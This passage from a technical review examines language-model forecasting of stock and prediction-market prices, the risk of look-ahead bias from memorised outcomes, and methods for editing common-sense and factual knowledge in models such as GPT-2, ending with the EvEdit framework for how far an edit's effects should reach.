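where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. So GPT-4's warning would make a fall only slightly likelier than a coin toss. For good news about the largest third of companies, the same calculation gives 51 per cent.

But there were 3,819 cases of bad news about small companies, so the uncertainty in their average is only about 7.10 / √3,819, or 0.11 per cent. The average fall is six times that. The true uncertainty is larger, because shares that react to news on the same day are not fully independent. Lopez-Lira and Tang allowed for this in a regression on all the overnight headlines, and the drift was still nearly seven times its uncertainty. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the pattern, even though almost half of the individual predictions were wrong.

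### Models, companies and trading costs

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared 12 models. The table shows nine of them, with the percentage of days on which each one's portfolio gained. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, scaled to a year, so a higher figure means a steadier profit. The last column leaves out companies small enough to rank in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by size.

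| Model | Weights | First reaction: days right | Drift: days right | Drift: Sharpe ratio | Same, without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 93 | 58 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 93 | 56 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 90 | 48 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| DistilBART | under 400 million | 87 | 56 | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| BART-Large | 400 million | 86 | 57 | 1.05 | 3.32 |
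| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 86 | 53 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| BERT | 110 million | 64 | 46 | −0.47 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55 | 53 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 53 | 48 | −0.64 | 0.07 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the ability to judge financial news emerges as models grow. The last column makes that doubtful for the drift, because BART-Large, a small model from 2019, did better than GPT-4 when the smallest companies were excluded. GPT-4's overall lead came from those companies. The scores of GPT-1 and GPT-2 also partly reflect how they were tested. Neither could follow instructions, so Lopez-Lira and Tang had each complete a sentence about the share price and counted words such as "soar" and "tumble" in the result.

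All these models are old, and newer ones don't always agree with one another. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models predict returns from the same headlines. They found that the predictions varied substantially between providers, and they attribute this to systematic differences in causal reasoning rather than random noise. The kind of input also matters. In *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023), ChatGPT did worse than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, at predicting share movements from tweets and past prices.

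Company size mattered more than almost any other factor. After bad news, the shares of the smallest third of companies kept falling during the day, while those of the largest third rose by 0.06 per cent. When Lopez-Lira and Tang weighted the portfolio by company size, its Sharpe ratio dropped from 2.97 to 0.56. They suggest that small companies' share prices take longer to reflect bad news because fewer skilled traders follow these companies and betting against a share is costly.

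Trading costs would have consumed much of the profit. The portfolio replaced nearly all its holdings every day, trading about 1.9 times its own value, so its average daily gain after costs was

0.336 − 1.9 × c

where c is the cost in per cent of buying a holding and later selling it. At a cost of 0.10 per cent, the gain falls to about 0.15 per cent a day. At 0.20 per cent it becomes a small loss. Large investors would find it hard to keep costs low enough, since their own orders move the price.

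The profit also shrank over time. The Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors began to use language models, which made prices reflect the news sooner. This may explain some of the later decline, but the largest drop, from late 2021 to 2022, came too early, since ChatGPT was released only in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March.

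### Remembering the outcome

A headline from 2019 would be a poor test of GPT-4's ability to predict market reactions, because its training data may include how the company's share price moved afterward. The model could then appear to predict the outcome while recalling it, which economists call look-ahead bias.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) measured how much GPT-4o could recall. For some dates before its training data ended in October 2023, the model gave the exact level of the S&P 500 share index. The researchers also asked it to forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5 per cent, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6 per cent of quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0 per cent of quarters after it, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 per cent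 of the time, but there were only a handful of these.

Hiding the names doesn't reliably help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a call between a company's managers and investors, with all the names, numbers, places and dates removed. GPT-4o still identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, and the date as the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

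If a model's training data included the outcome, a correct forecast is equally consistent with skill and memory. A wrong forecast is no more informative, since the model may be imitating a forecaster who lacked that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no prompt can remove this ambiguity, and that training a model to forget doesn't remove it either, because the model may only have learned to suppress the information.

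Look-ahead bias can affect even tasks that don't look like forecasting. Suppose a model judges the tone of a 2007 newspaper article about the housing market. A reader at the time might have called it optimistic, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may classify it as a warning. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which forecasts the whole stock market from newspaper reports, argues that look-ahead bias is a minor concern because GPT-3.5 learned the meaning of language, which changes little over time. The housing example weakens that argument, because knowledge of the crash can change how a model interprets the article even though the words mean the same as they did in 2007.

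Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on events from after its training data ends, if there are enough of them, or by using a model trained only on text from before a chosen date. The strictest form of the first approach is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by asking for official economic figures before their release.

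*Large Language Models* (2024), a statistical guide for economists, argues fairly confidently that careful choice of model and design can keep lookahead bias under control. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. Such a test can reveal memorisation, but failing to find it is less conclusive, because a different prompt might still elicit the memorised information.

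The headline study uses the first design, but its profits were highest just after GPT-4's training data ended and then faded, as they also would if some later text had been included in that data. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's lead in predicting the drift grew from zero in 2021 to a peak in 2023, whereas leaked knowledge should have helped most at the start. The comparison would miss a leak that helped both models equally. BART-Large's results are more reassuring, because it was released in 2019 and can't have memorised share prices from 2022, yet it predicted the drift well for all but the smallest companies.

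### A model of how news moves beliefs

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 69 cents suggests that traders put the chance at roughly 69 per cent. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWM-Bench, a collection of 12,789 daily price changes from the two leading markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. On most days a contract's price hardly moves, so the collection leaves out many of the quiet days. Each change comes with up to 30 news items from the three days before the new price.

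Their own system, the social world model, starts with a language model that estimates the effect of a single event. Given the question, the contract's prices over the past 16 days and one news item, the model predicts how much the price will change by the next day. The system also has a "null event", which means that nothing relevant happened. Its predicted change is always zero, so without news the best guess for tomorrow's price is today's.

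To train this model, Yu and colleagues needed to know which news item had moved each price, and no such record exists. They had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, supply the labels with hindsight. It saw the price after the change and gave each news item a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to have caused the move. They turned each score into odds, o = s / (1 − s), and then into a weight:

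wᵢ = oᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ oⱼ)

The 1 in the denominator represents the null event. If two news items score 0.9 and 0.2, their odds are 9 and 0.25. The first gets 88 per cent of the weight, the second 2 per cent and the null event 10 per cent. If every score is low, most of the weight goes to the null event.

A real forecast can't use hindsight, so another small model learned to estimate these weights without seeing the new price. The forecast combines its weights with the predicted effects, written here as μ:

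next price = current price + Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ

In one example, the contract is about a meeting between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. News of a possible peace deal between Russia and Ukraine gets a weight of 0.583 and a predicted effect of +12 cents, so it adds 7 cents to the forecast. News that Britain is tracking a Russian spy ship gets a small weight and a predicted effect of −2 cents. Both directions make sense, and neither story mentions the chance of a meeting.

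### Scores on Kalshi and Polymarket

Yu and colleagues trained the systems on price changes from before November 2025 and tested them on later ones. The table shows the percentage of price moves whose direction each system predicted correctly, excluding prices that didn't move. The "news found" columns cover moves for which the large model, with hindsight, identified a cause in the news.

| System | Kalshi, all | Kalshi, news found | Polymarket, all | Polymarket, news found |
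|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Past prices only** | | | | |
| Autoformer | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| DLinear | 49.2 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| Informer | 45.9 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| iTransformer | 53.2 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| TimeMixer | 54.9 | 37.3 | 59.0 | 48.5 |
| TimesNet | 54.3 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| PatchTST | 53.6 | 28.9 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| **Prices and news, no extra training** | | | | |
| TimeCAP | 42.9 | 54.2 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
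| Qwen3-8B | 45.4 | 52.8 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 38.7 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.4 | 71.8 | 36.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 53.4 |
| **Prices and news, fine-tuned** | | | | |
| Time-LLM | 56.7 | 43.0 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| ChatTime | 51.4 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 51.2 |
| FNF | 43.0 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| LLMForecasting | 52.1 | 76.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Social world model | 58.9 | 84.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
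| The same, using hindsight weights | 18.7 | 89.4 | 11.3 | 84.4 |

On Kalshi, the social world model correctly predicted 58.9 per cent of the moves, compared with 56.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Yu and colleagues report this as a 4 per cent gain, which is the relative difference. The absolute difference is 2.5 percentage points, or at most 19 of the 760 test cases, and could be due to chance. On Polymarket, eight systems did better than the social world model, and six of them were given no news.

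The measure also penalises forecasts of no change, which are always wrong because it counts only prices that moved. GPT-5.5 scored 33.7 per cent on Polymarket, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing up or down at random, most likely because it often repeated the current price. The social world model adds up small effects from many news items, so it almost never forecasts a change of exactly zero.

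Its scores of 84.5 and 68.5 per cent on cases where the large model had found a cause are more impressive, but those cases were selected partly with hindsight. The large model was prompted to score a news item zero if it should have pushed the price the opposite way from the actual move. This removes cases in which the news pointed up but the price fell, which a forecaster who reads the news sensibly is most likely to get wrong.

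The last row of the table shows how much this selection matters. With hindsight weights, the system predicts a change only where the large model found a cause. Its two Kalshi scores therefore imply that the large model found a cause for about 21 per cent of the moves. On the other 79 per cent, the social world model and GPT-5.5 were each right about 52 per cent of the time, so the lead on Kalshi comes entirely from the moves that the large model could explain afterwards.

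Over all the test cases, the social world model's average error was larger than that of a forecast of no change, by 1 per cent on Kalshi and 14 per cent on Polymarket. Where the large model had found a cause, the social world model's errors were 20 per cent smaller on Kalshi and 7 per cent smaller on Polymarket.

Look-ahead bias is unlikely to have inflated these results. The social world model is built on Qwen3-8B, which came out in April 2025, before the test period. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the test period ended, so any outcomes in its training data would have helped the baseline.

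### One event for each price move

The social world model assumes that a single event drives each move. Yu and colleagues support this by showing that the one news item with the highest hindsight score predicts the change as well as the whole set does. But the scores come from a model used to look for causes, and models differ widely in how often they find one. Qwen3.5-397B identified a cause for 11.9 per cent of the moves, while the smaller Qwen3-32B identified one for 47.8 per cent. This fourfold difference makes the labels a weak basis for saying how many events drive a move.

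The assumption can also distort what the system learns. Suppose a contract pays out if Inter Milan win the league, and its price rises by 12 cents on the day Messi signs. A rival's best goalkeeper is injured the same day. If the labels attribute the whole rise to the transfer, the system learns that a signing like Messi's adds 12 cents to the price, when it may have added only 8. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate an event's effect in such cases.

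Assuming that prices stay the same without news is also a simplification, and it fits Kalshi better than Polymarket. On Kalshi, 17 per cent of large moves later reversed, compared with 42 per cent on Polymarket. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a price that suddenly jumps on Polymarket to fall somewhat even without news. This may be why systems given only past prices did so well there.

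The second assumption is that events are independent of the market, given the current price. This is plausible for a scheduled announcement. In one of the better examples, an article reported that the Bank of Japan would weigh the pros and cons of raising interest rates, and the price of a contract on a rate increase then rose from 69 to 84 cents. The assumption fails when the news is about the market itself, or when something else causes both the news and the price move.

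The large model's labels include a failure of this kind. A contract on whether Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 32 to 22.5 cents and later recovered. The large model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It used the same article to explain moves in several other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the shared topic.

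The timing of the news makes independence harder to defend. The news comes from the three days before the new price, so some of it predates the last price the system sees, and traders may already have reacted to it. An article published on the day of the move may describe a change that has already begun. Yu and colleagues accept that without independence, their system predicts prices but does not show what causes them to move.

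### A consequence is not a price reaction

The Humana headline shows why a price can move when a company's business has not changed. Suppose a share is worth L if a takeover fails and H if it succeeds, and traders put the chance of success at p. Ignoring interest and risk, the price is

L + p(H − L)

Suppose traders think a takeover will succeed with probability p, and the target's shares will be worth H if it does and L if it doesn't. The price then rises by (1 − p)(H − L) if the takeover succeeds and falls by p(H − L) if it fails. With L at $100, H at $130 and p at 40 per cent, the share trades at $112. If the bidder withdraws, the price falls to $100, although the insurer's business is the same as the day before. If traders had been 95 per cent sure of the deal, its completion would have added only $1.50.

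A model can therefore infer a consequence correctly and still get the price wrong if it misjudges what traders already expected, as with Inter Milan's shares after the Messi transfer. A headline that includes the analysts' forecast removes most of this difficulty, which may be one reason GPT-4 did so well on earnings.

Traders can also be slow or mistaken. In the headline study, prices kept drifting for about two days in the direction GPT-4 had predicted, so the opening price understated the market's eventual reaction. On Polymarket, a model that correctly dismissed a rumour would have been marked wrong on the day the price jumped, and its score would not have been corrected when the price later reversed.

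Some wrong predictions are failures of inference. Yu and colleagues asked the social world model how news of record Japanese corporate profits, helped by a weak yen, would affect the price of a contract on a rise in interest rates. It predicted that the price would fall by 13 cents, apparently because it reasoned that companies were doing well and policy could stay as it was. Yu and colleagues expect the price to rise, because a weak yen makes imports more expensive and puts pressure on the central bank to raise rates. From the wrong sign of the price change alone, nobody could have told whether the model had misunderstood the effect of the weak yen or misjudged what traders were expecting.

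## Editing common-sense judgments in GPT-2

A model that treats a weak yen as giving a central bank less reason to raise interest rates will keep misjudging news from Japan, however much of it the prompt contains. The general judgment needs correcting. Gupta and colleagues, whose work Peng and colleagues cite for the notion of common sense in ELKEN, tried to make such corrections directly in two OpenAI models from 2019, GPT-2 Large and the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL. They worked with much simpler judgments than one about interest rates. They gave the model a short statement, such as "soil absorbs oil", which it had to label True if plausible and False if not.

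### Why plausibility is harder to edit than a fact

Common-sense questions often have many right answers, as with the colours of an apple, so an editing method has no single wrong word to replace. Asking the model to judge statements as True or False avoids this problem, but plausibility depends on the subject, verb and object together, whereas most of what a model needs to answer a question about the Eiffel Tower is tied to the tower's name. Soil, for example, absorbs oil but not fire, so a model cannot judge such statements from what it knows about soil alone.

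The statements came from two collections. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events, such as a man swallowing a paintball, and 20Q has 5,096 that people wrote while playing Twenty Questions. GPT-2 XL initially judged 51 to 52 per cent of them correctly, about as well as guessing. Gupta and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it separately on 1,225 statements from PEP3k and 2,006 from 20Q, which raised its accuracy to about 76 per cent. They then used edits to correct the remaining mistakes.

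### Causal tracing

To find where to edit, Gupta and colleagues used causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues had applied to the Space Needle. It starts from statements that the model judges correctly. Suppose that GPT-2 gives "people eat bread" a 0.9 probability of being True, and that random noise added to the code for "eat" lowers this to 0.5. If restoring one internal state, at one word and one layer, brings the probability back up to 0.7, that state has an indirect effect of 0.2:

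IE = P(right answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(right answer, with noise)

Averaging over many statements shows which states matter most. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP, which processes each word's state separately. Holding one part at its noisy values during the restoration shows how much of the effect passes through it.

Before the first fine-tuning, the traces showed no pattern. Afterwards, the effect was strongest in the early MLP layers, at the last token of the word that had received noise. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the effect on PEP3k peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object. Because the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, it may reflect how the model learned this True-or-False task as much as where it keeps its general knowledge. The traces come only from the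 model's correct judgments, so the method also assumes that the model handles its wrong judgments in the same place.

### From a trace to an edit

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues developed after ROME, can edit thousands of facts at once. Both GPT-2 models had judged "soil absorbs oil" to be False. To correct this, MEMIT first searches for a small adjustment to the internal state at the chosen word that makes the model answer True. It then changes the MLP weights so that the model produces the adjustment by itself. Let the columns of K be the keys for all the statements being edited, and let R be the difference between the values that would give the right answers and the values the present weights give. The change to the weights is

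Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where C summarises the keys of other knowledge. This is the exact solution to the minimisation problem given earlier for locate-then-edit methods, and a larger C protects other knowledge more strongly. MEMIT spreads the change over five layers, ending at the one where the trace peaks.

Gupta and colleagues changed two of these choices. MEMIT always edits at the subject, and they also tried the verb and the object. They also looked for the group of layers with the highest average effect, not just the layers up to the peak. In their worked example, the effect rises from zero at layer 1 to a peak of 0.5 at layer 5, then falls more slowly, to 0.3 at layer 8. MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, where the effect averages 0.22, but it averages 0.38 across layers 4 to 8. They tried both kinds of group and some neighbouring ones, and kept whichever did best on a validation set.

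On that set, the changes raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score, which here is almost the same as accuracy, from 90.51 to 95.09 per cent for PEP3k and from 90.32 to 92.31 per cent for 20Q. Some gain was likely, because the options searched included those MEMIT uses.

The trace poorly predicted which layers to edit at the object. On PEP3k the effect peaked at layer 12, but the best object edit changed layers 3 to 5, which Gupta and colleagues had added to the search after noticing a smaller, earlier peak. They also traced the model again after the verb edit and found a much stronger effect at the verb, which they take to confirm that the judgment is localised there. But the edit had just written its corrections at the verb, so a trace would show them there regardless of where the model had stored its common sense before.

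### Errors corrected and right answers lost

The main test used 1,531 new statements from PEP3k and 2,548 from 20Q. Gupta and colleagues compared editing with a second round of fine-tuning on the statements the model had got wrong. One version ran for a fixed number of passes, and the other stopped at the point with the best score. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Dataset and method | F1 | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
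|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, before correction | 76.47 | – | – |
| PEP3k, best edit (verb) | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 |
| PEP3k, fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 |
| PEP3k, fine-tuning, stopped early | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 |
| 20Q, before correction | 75.77 | – | – |
| 20Q, best edit (object) | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |
| 20Q, fine-tuning, fixed length | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |
| 20Q, fine-tuning, stopped early | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.80 |

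On PEP3k, the model initially made about 360 errors. The verb edit corrected about 318 of them but made about 82 correct answers wrong. Fixed-length fine-tuning corrected about 356 but made nearly 650 correct answers wrong. Stopping early prevented most of these new errors, but fine-tuning then corrected only half of the original ones, even though Gupta and colleagues chose the stopping point using scores on the test statements themselves.

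The edits supplied the right answers to statements the model had misjudged, and the test included those same statements, so these F1 scores do not measure how well the edited model judges statements it has never seen. The rise from 76.47 to 91.90 shows that the method can store a few hundred corrections without much damage, using settings chosen on other data. Gupta and colleagues built what they call a probe set to test whether anything beyond the corrected statements improved.

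### What else changes with "soil absorbs oil"

The probe set starts from 265 PEP3k statements and 381 20Q statements that both GPT-2 models had misclassified. GPT-3 wrote related statements for each one. Correcting the answer for "soil absorbs oil" should also change the answers for "dirt absorbs oil", "soil consumes oil" and "soil absorbs grease" to True, along with those for looser paraphrases such as "land absorbs oil". It should not change the answers for "rocks absorb oil" and "soil absorbs fire".

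On PEP3k, the verb edit generalized well when the subject or object was replaced by a close relative. Accuracy rose from 21 to 57 per cent for new subjects and from 23 to 71 per cent for new objects. It rose only from 23 to 34 per cent when the verb itself changed, and from 34 to 37 per cent for full paraphrases. The subject and object edits were also weakest when the word they targeted changed. An edit therefore seems largely tied to the edited word, so a model edited to label "soil absorbs oil" as true may still label "soil soaks up oil" as false.

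GPT-2's left-to-right processing helps explain this. Its internal state at "absorbs" depends on "soil" and "absorbs" but not on "oil", which comes later. An edit at the verb therefore makes the same adjustment for "soil absorbs grease" and "soil absorbs fire". Later layers could still distinguish the two sentences, but the edit changed 43 per cent of the model's answers when the new object was unrelated.

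Some of those changes may have been improvements. The probe set includes the implausible statement "tree kicks ball", which both models had accepted, and treats "house kicks ball" as an unrelated statement whose answer should stay the same. If a model generalised from the edit that things without legs can't kick, it would correctly reject "house kicks ball" too, but the test would count that change as damage. Such locality scores can therefore penalise the generalisation that a common-sense edit should produce.

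### A corrected judgment and its reasons

GPT-3 also wrote two statements explaining each judgment. For "soil absorbs oil", they are "oil is liquid, so it spreads over surface" and "soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". Gupta and colleagues expected a successful edit to make the model accept more of these explanations. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in per cent. The "unrelated" columns give the share of answers to unrelated statements that stayed the same.

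| Method | PEP3k: corrected | PEP3k: explanations right | PEP3k: unrelated | 20Q: corrected | 20Q: explanations right | 20Q: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 31.13 | 100 | 0 | 39.38 | 100 |
| Subject edit | 72.08 | 35.85 | 72.68 | 61.94 | 37.93 | 79.11 |
| Verb edit | 87.92 | 31.13 | 58.15 | 35.70 | 37.80 | 86.69 |
| Object edit | 75.47 | 34.72 | 57.96 | 72.18 | 41.90 | 84.25 |
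| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 39.63 | 55.66 | 77.09 | 21.52 | 35.41 | 86.95 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 99.62 | 62.26 | 25.89 | 79.27 | 40.72 | 38.37 |

The verb edit corrected 87.92 per cent of the PEP3k judgments, more than any other edit. But the model got 165 of the 530 explaining statements right both before and after the edit, though individual answers may have changed in both directions. The other two edits added 4 or 5 points on PEP3k, and no edit added more than 3 on 20Q.

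Fine-tuning seems to do much better on PEP3k, but the test makes this easy to misread. Every explanation is true, so any change that makes a model answer True more often will raise its score. The fixed-length version also changed about three-quarters of its answers to unrelated statements. If it reversed its answers to the explanations at the same rate, regardless of their meaning, it would get

0.31 × 0.26 + 0.69 × 0.74 ≈ 0.59

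or 59 per cent right, close to the 62 it achieved. That can't account for the early-stopped version, which changed far fewer unrelated answers and still reached 55.66 per cent. But its gain did not recur. On 20Q its score fell by 4 points, and in GPT-2 Large on PEP3k it rose by less than 2.

Of the three edits, only the object edit helped with both models and both datasets. In GPT-2 Large, it raised accuracy on the explanations from 32.08 to 46.04 per cent on PEP3k and from 27.72 to 35.68 per cent on 20Q. The model has processed the whole statement by the time it reaches the object, which may be why an edit there connects better with the reasons. All of these scores are still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

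The low starting scores, with two-thirds of the explanations rejected, may be partly due to wording. The first fine-tuning used bare statements of the form "soil absorbs oil", while many of the explanations contain words such as "so" and "cannot".

Correcting a judgment also probably should not change beliefs about the reasons for it. Someone who learns that soil absorbs oil may already have known that soil is porous but never applied the fact. In that case, the edit should leave the belief about porosity unchanged. Statements about consequences, such as whether engine oil is hard to remove from a flower bed, would be a better test, but the probe set has none. Such statements would also be closer to tendencies, where a model must reason forwards from what it has learned.

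Gupta and colleagues conclude that their method "effectively generalizes on related and unrelated neighborhoods" and that fine-tuning involves much larger trade-offs. The results support the second conclusion, most clearly on 20Q, where the object edit got 49 per cent of the related statements right, explanations included, and early-stopped fine-tuning got 36 per cent, while the two kept almost equal shares of the unrelated answers unchanged. The claim of good generalisation is harder to accept, because 49 per cent was also the best average for any edit of GPT-2 XL. The edits did help, since the average before editing was 32 per cent, which was low because the probe set was built around the models' mistakes. But a method that leaves half of the closely related judgments wrong has mostly corrected individual sentences.

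### Free text and general concepts

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) moves from True-or-False judgments to free text. In one of its benchmark's 15,600 items, the prompt describes a person about to get married, and the model is taught to answer that they want to "live happily ever after". Having many right answers is again a problem, because wanting a big party would be just as sensible. The paper also traces where models handle this knowledge, using other language models to rate how close the output comes to the target. In these experiments, the knowledge was spread across many layers, in the attention components as well as the MLPs.

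The proposed remedy, DEM, selects the three layers that most change the direction of the model's internal state for each item, and edits both the attention and the MLP in those layers. On GPT-J, it scored 60.3 for teaching the target answer, compared with 45.6 for MEMIT and 56.8 for PMET, the strongest earlier method. When the layers were not chosen separately for each item, a separate common-sense score fell from 41.7 to 31.5, which suggests that a fixed location is too rigid. The evidence for editing attention is weaker, since leaving it unedited led to a drop of only 1.8 points, compared with 41.5 for the MLPs. Tracing can apparently locate knowledge in parts of the model that hardly need editing.

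*CONKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes ConKE, a method that widens the edit itself. VERA, a program trained to rate plausibility, first finds implausible statements in a model's output. GPT-4o then restates the knowledge to be edited in general concepts and applies those concepts to new cases, so "soil absorbs oil" might become "a porous material absorbs a liquid", and then "a sponge absorbs milk". This produced about 160,000 pieces of knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues used to edit four models of 6 to 8 billion weights with MEMIT and two other methods.

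The edited models produced more plausible statements, and the best of them improved on five common-sense question sets. Edits that included the general concepts also worked better than edits without them. This is promising because the general concept contains the reason that the GPT-2 edits failed to convey. However, including the concepts added many more examples, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate the effect of abstraction from the effect of having more examples. They used VERA both to choose what to edit and to score the result, and the two human experts who checked the statements saw only those that had already passed VERA. Nobody asked the edited models whether they accepted the reasons for their new judgments.

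*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) studies edits that teach a model personal exceptions to common sense. One of its 900 edits says that a butter knife is kept in the garage toolbox and used to tighten screws. After 50 edits with AlphaEdit, the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions that required applying the new knowledge, such as what could replace a lost butter knife. GPT-2 XL scored 84 per cent with Gupta and colleagues' version of MEMIT, so the difference may come from the model rather than the editing method. The questions were multiple-choice with the newly taught answer among the options, which favours any edit that simply makes those words more likely.

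### From GPT-2 to current models

No one seems to have published results for the explaining statements on an edited model newer than GPT-2, so the evidence on whether the gap persists is indirect.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in models' internal activity that separate probable events from improbable, impossible and nonsensical ones, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday, respectively. These directions were much less reliable in models with under 2 billion weights, including GPT-2 XL, than in larger ones. In the larger models, they usually separated the categories better than the probability the model gave to the sentence, a measure that *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) also found unreliable for telling impossible events from improbable ones. A correction to a larger model could therefore build on a clearer distinction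 between plausible and implausible events, though nobody has shown that it does.

The layers that worked for editing GPT-2 may not work for later models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced factual recall in 17 models. The GPT and Llama families relied mainly on early MLP layers, as Gupta and colleagues had found for plausibility judgments. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on early attention layers, which MEMIT does not change.

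For facts, the gap between recalling an edit and reasoning from it has narrowed. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5 per cent of the facts that ROME had edited but answered only 12.5 per cent of multi-step questions that depended on them. A newer method, which edits the parts of the model active during multi-step questions, raised the score on those questions to 49 per cent. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the old methods on newer models, asking multi-step questions as an ordinary chatbot user would. After editing with ROME, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the edited facts, up from 6.4 before.

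The newer models usually wrote out the intermediate step, so they could retrieve the edited fact and reason from it. GPT-2 could not do this when it answered only True or False. A current model might similarly write that soil absorbs oil before giving advice about a spill. That would help it infer consequences, but would not supply a missing reason. The edits were also still tied too closely to single words. After a MEMIT edit, Qwen3.5-9B preferred the new answer to the correct one in 75 per cent of cases when asked something else about the same subject.

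An edit can also fail to carry over when the question is asked in a different form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, one of which changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English. On one widely used dataset, the model completed 93.4 per cent of the edited sentences with the new answer. When it was asked whether the same sentences were true or false, its answers agreed with the new facts only 37.3 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues edited and tested only in the True-or-False format, so a GPT-2 model that answers True to "soil absorbs oil" might still write that oil runs off soil.

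## EvEdit: how far the effects of an edit should reach

Gupta and colleagues had to decide in advance which judgments should change along with "soil absorbs oil", and some of their decisions were debatable. Plain facts raise the same difficulty. Suppose an edit tells a model that Messi plays for Inter Milan, and nothing more. He may have transferred there, or gone on loan for a season, or the model's record may have been mistaken and he has been in Milan for years. All three readings give him the same club, but they differ on much else:

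| Question | Transfer | Loan | Mistaken record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which club holds his long-term contract? | Inter Milan | Inter Miami | Inter Milan, all along |
| Where will he probably play the season after next? | Inter Milan | Inter Miami | Inter Milan |
| Did he play for Inter Miami last month? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What will happen to Inter Milan's ticket revenue? | It rises | It rises for a season | Nothing new |

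On the third reading, nothing in the world has changed, so there is no reason to expect ticket revenue to change. A test that counts "rise" as the right answer therefore depends on reading the edit as a move.

### The beliefs a model reasons from

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) says the problem is that most edits don't state their "deduction anchor". This is the part of a model's existing knowledge that it may go on treating as true while it works out what else the edit changes. Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The model already believes that Tokyo is in Japan and that the tower is in France. If the belief about Tokyo is the anchor, the tower must now be in Japan. But the edit doesn't rule out using the belief about the tower as the anchor instead, which leads to the silly conclusion that Tokyo is in France.

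In symbols, let K be what the model knows, E the edit and A the anchor, which is a subset of K. Let B(X) be everything that follows logically from a set of statements X. The editing boundary is B(A ∪ E), everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. If D is the set of old beliefs that the boundary contradicts, the edited model should know

K′ = B((K without D) ∪ E)

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work used either an empty anchor or the largest one, and that both fail for edits like the Eiffel Tower one. With an empty anchor, the edit alone contradicts neither old belief, so the model keeps both, although they can't both be true once the tower is in Tokyo. The largest anchor contains every belief that the edit doesn't contradict by itself. That includes both old beliefs, so the model reasons from conflicting premises. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction,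 but Liu and colleagues expect a language model to become uncertain instead, because it can't give a high probability to two conflicting answers at once.

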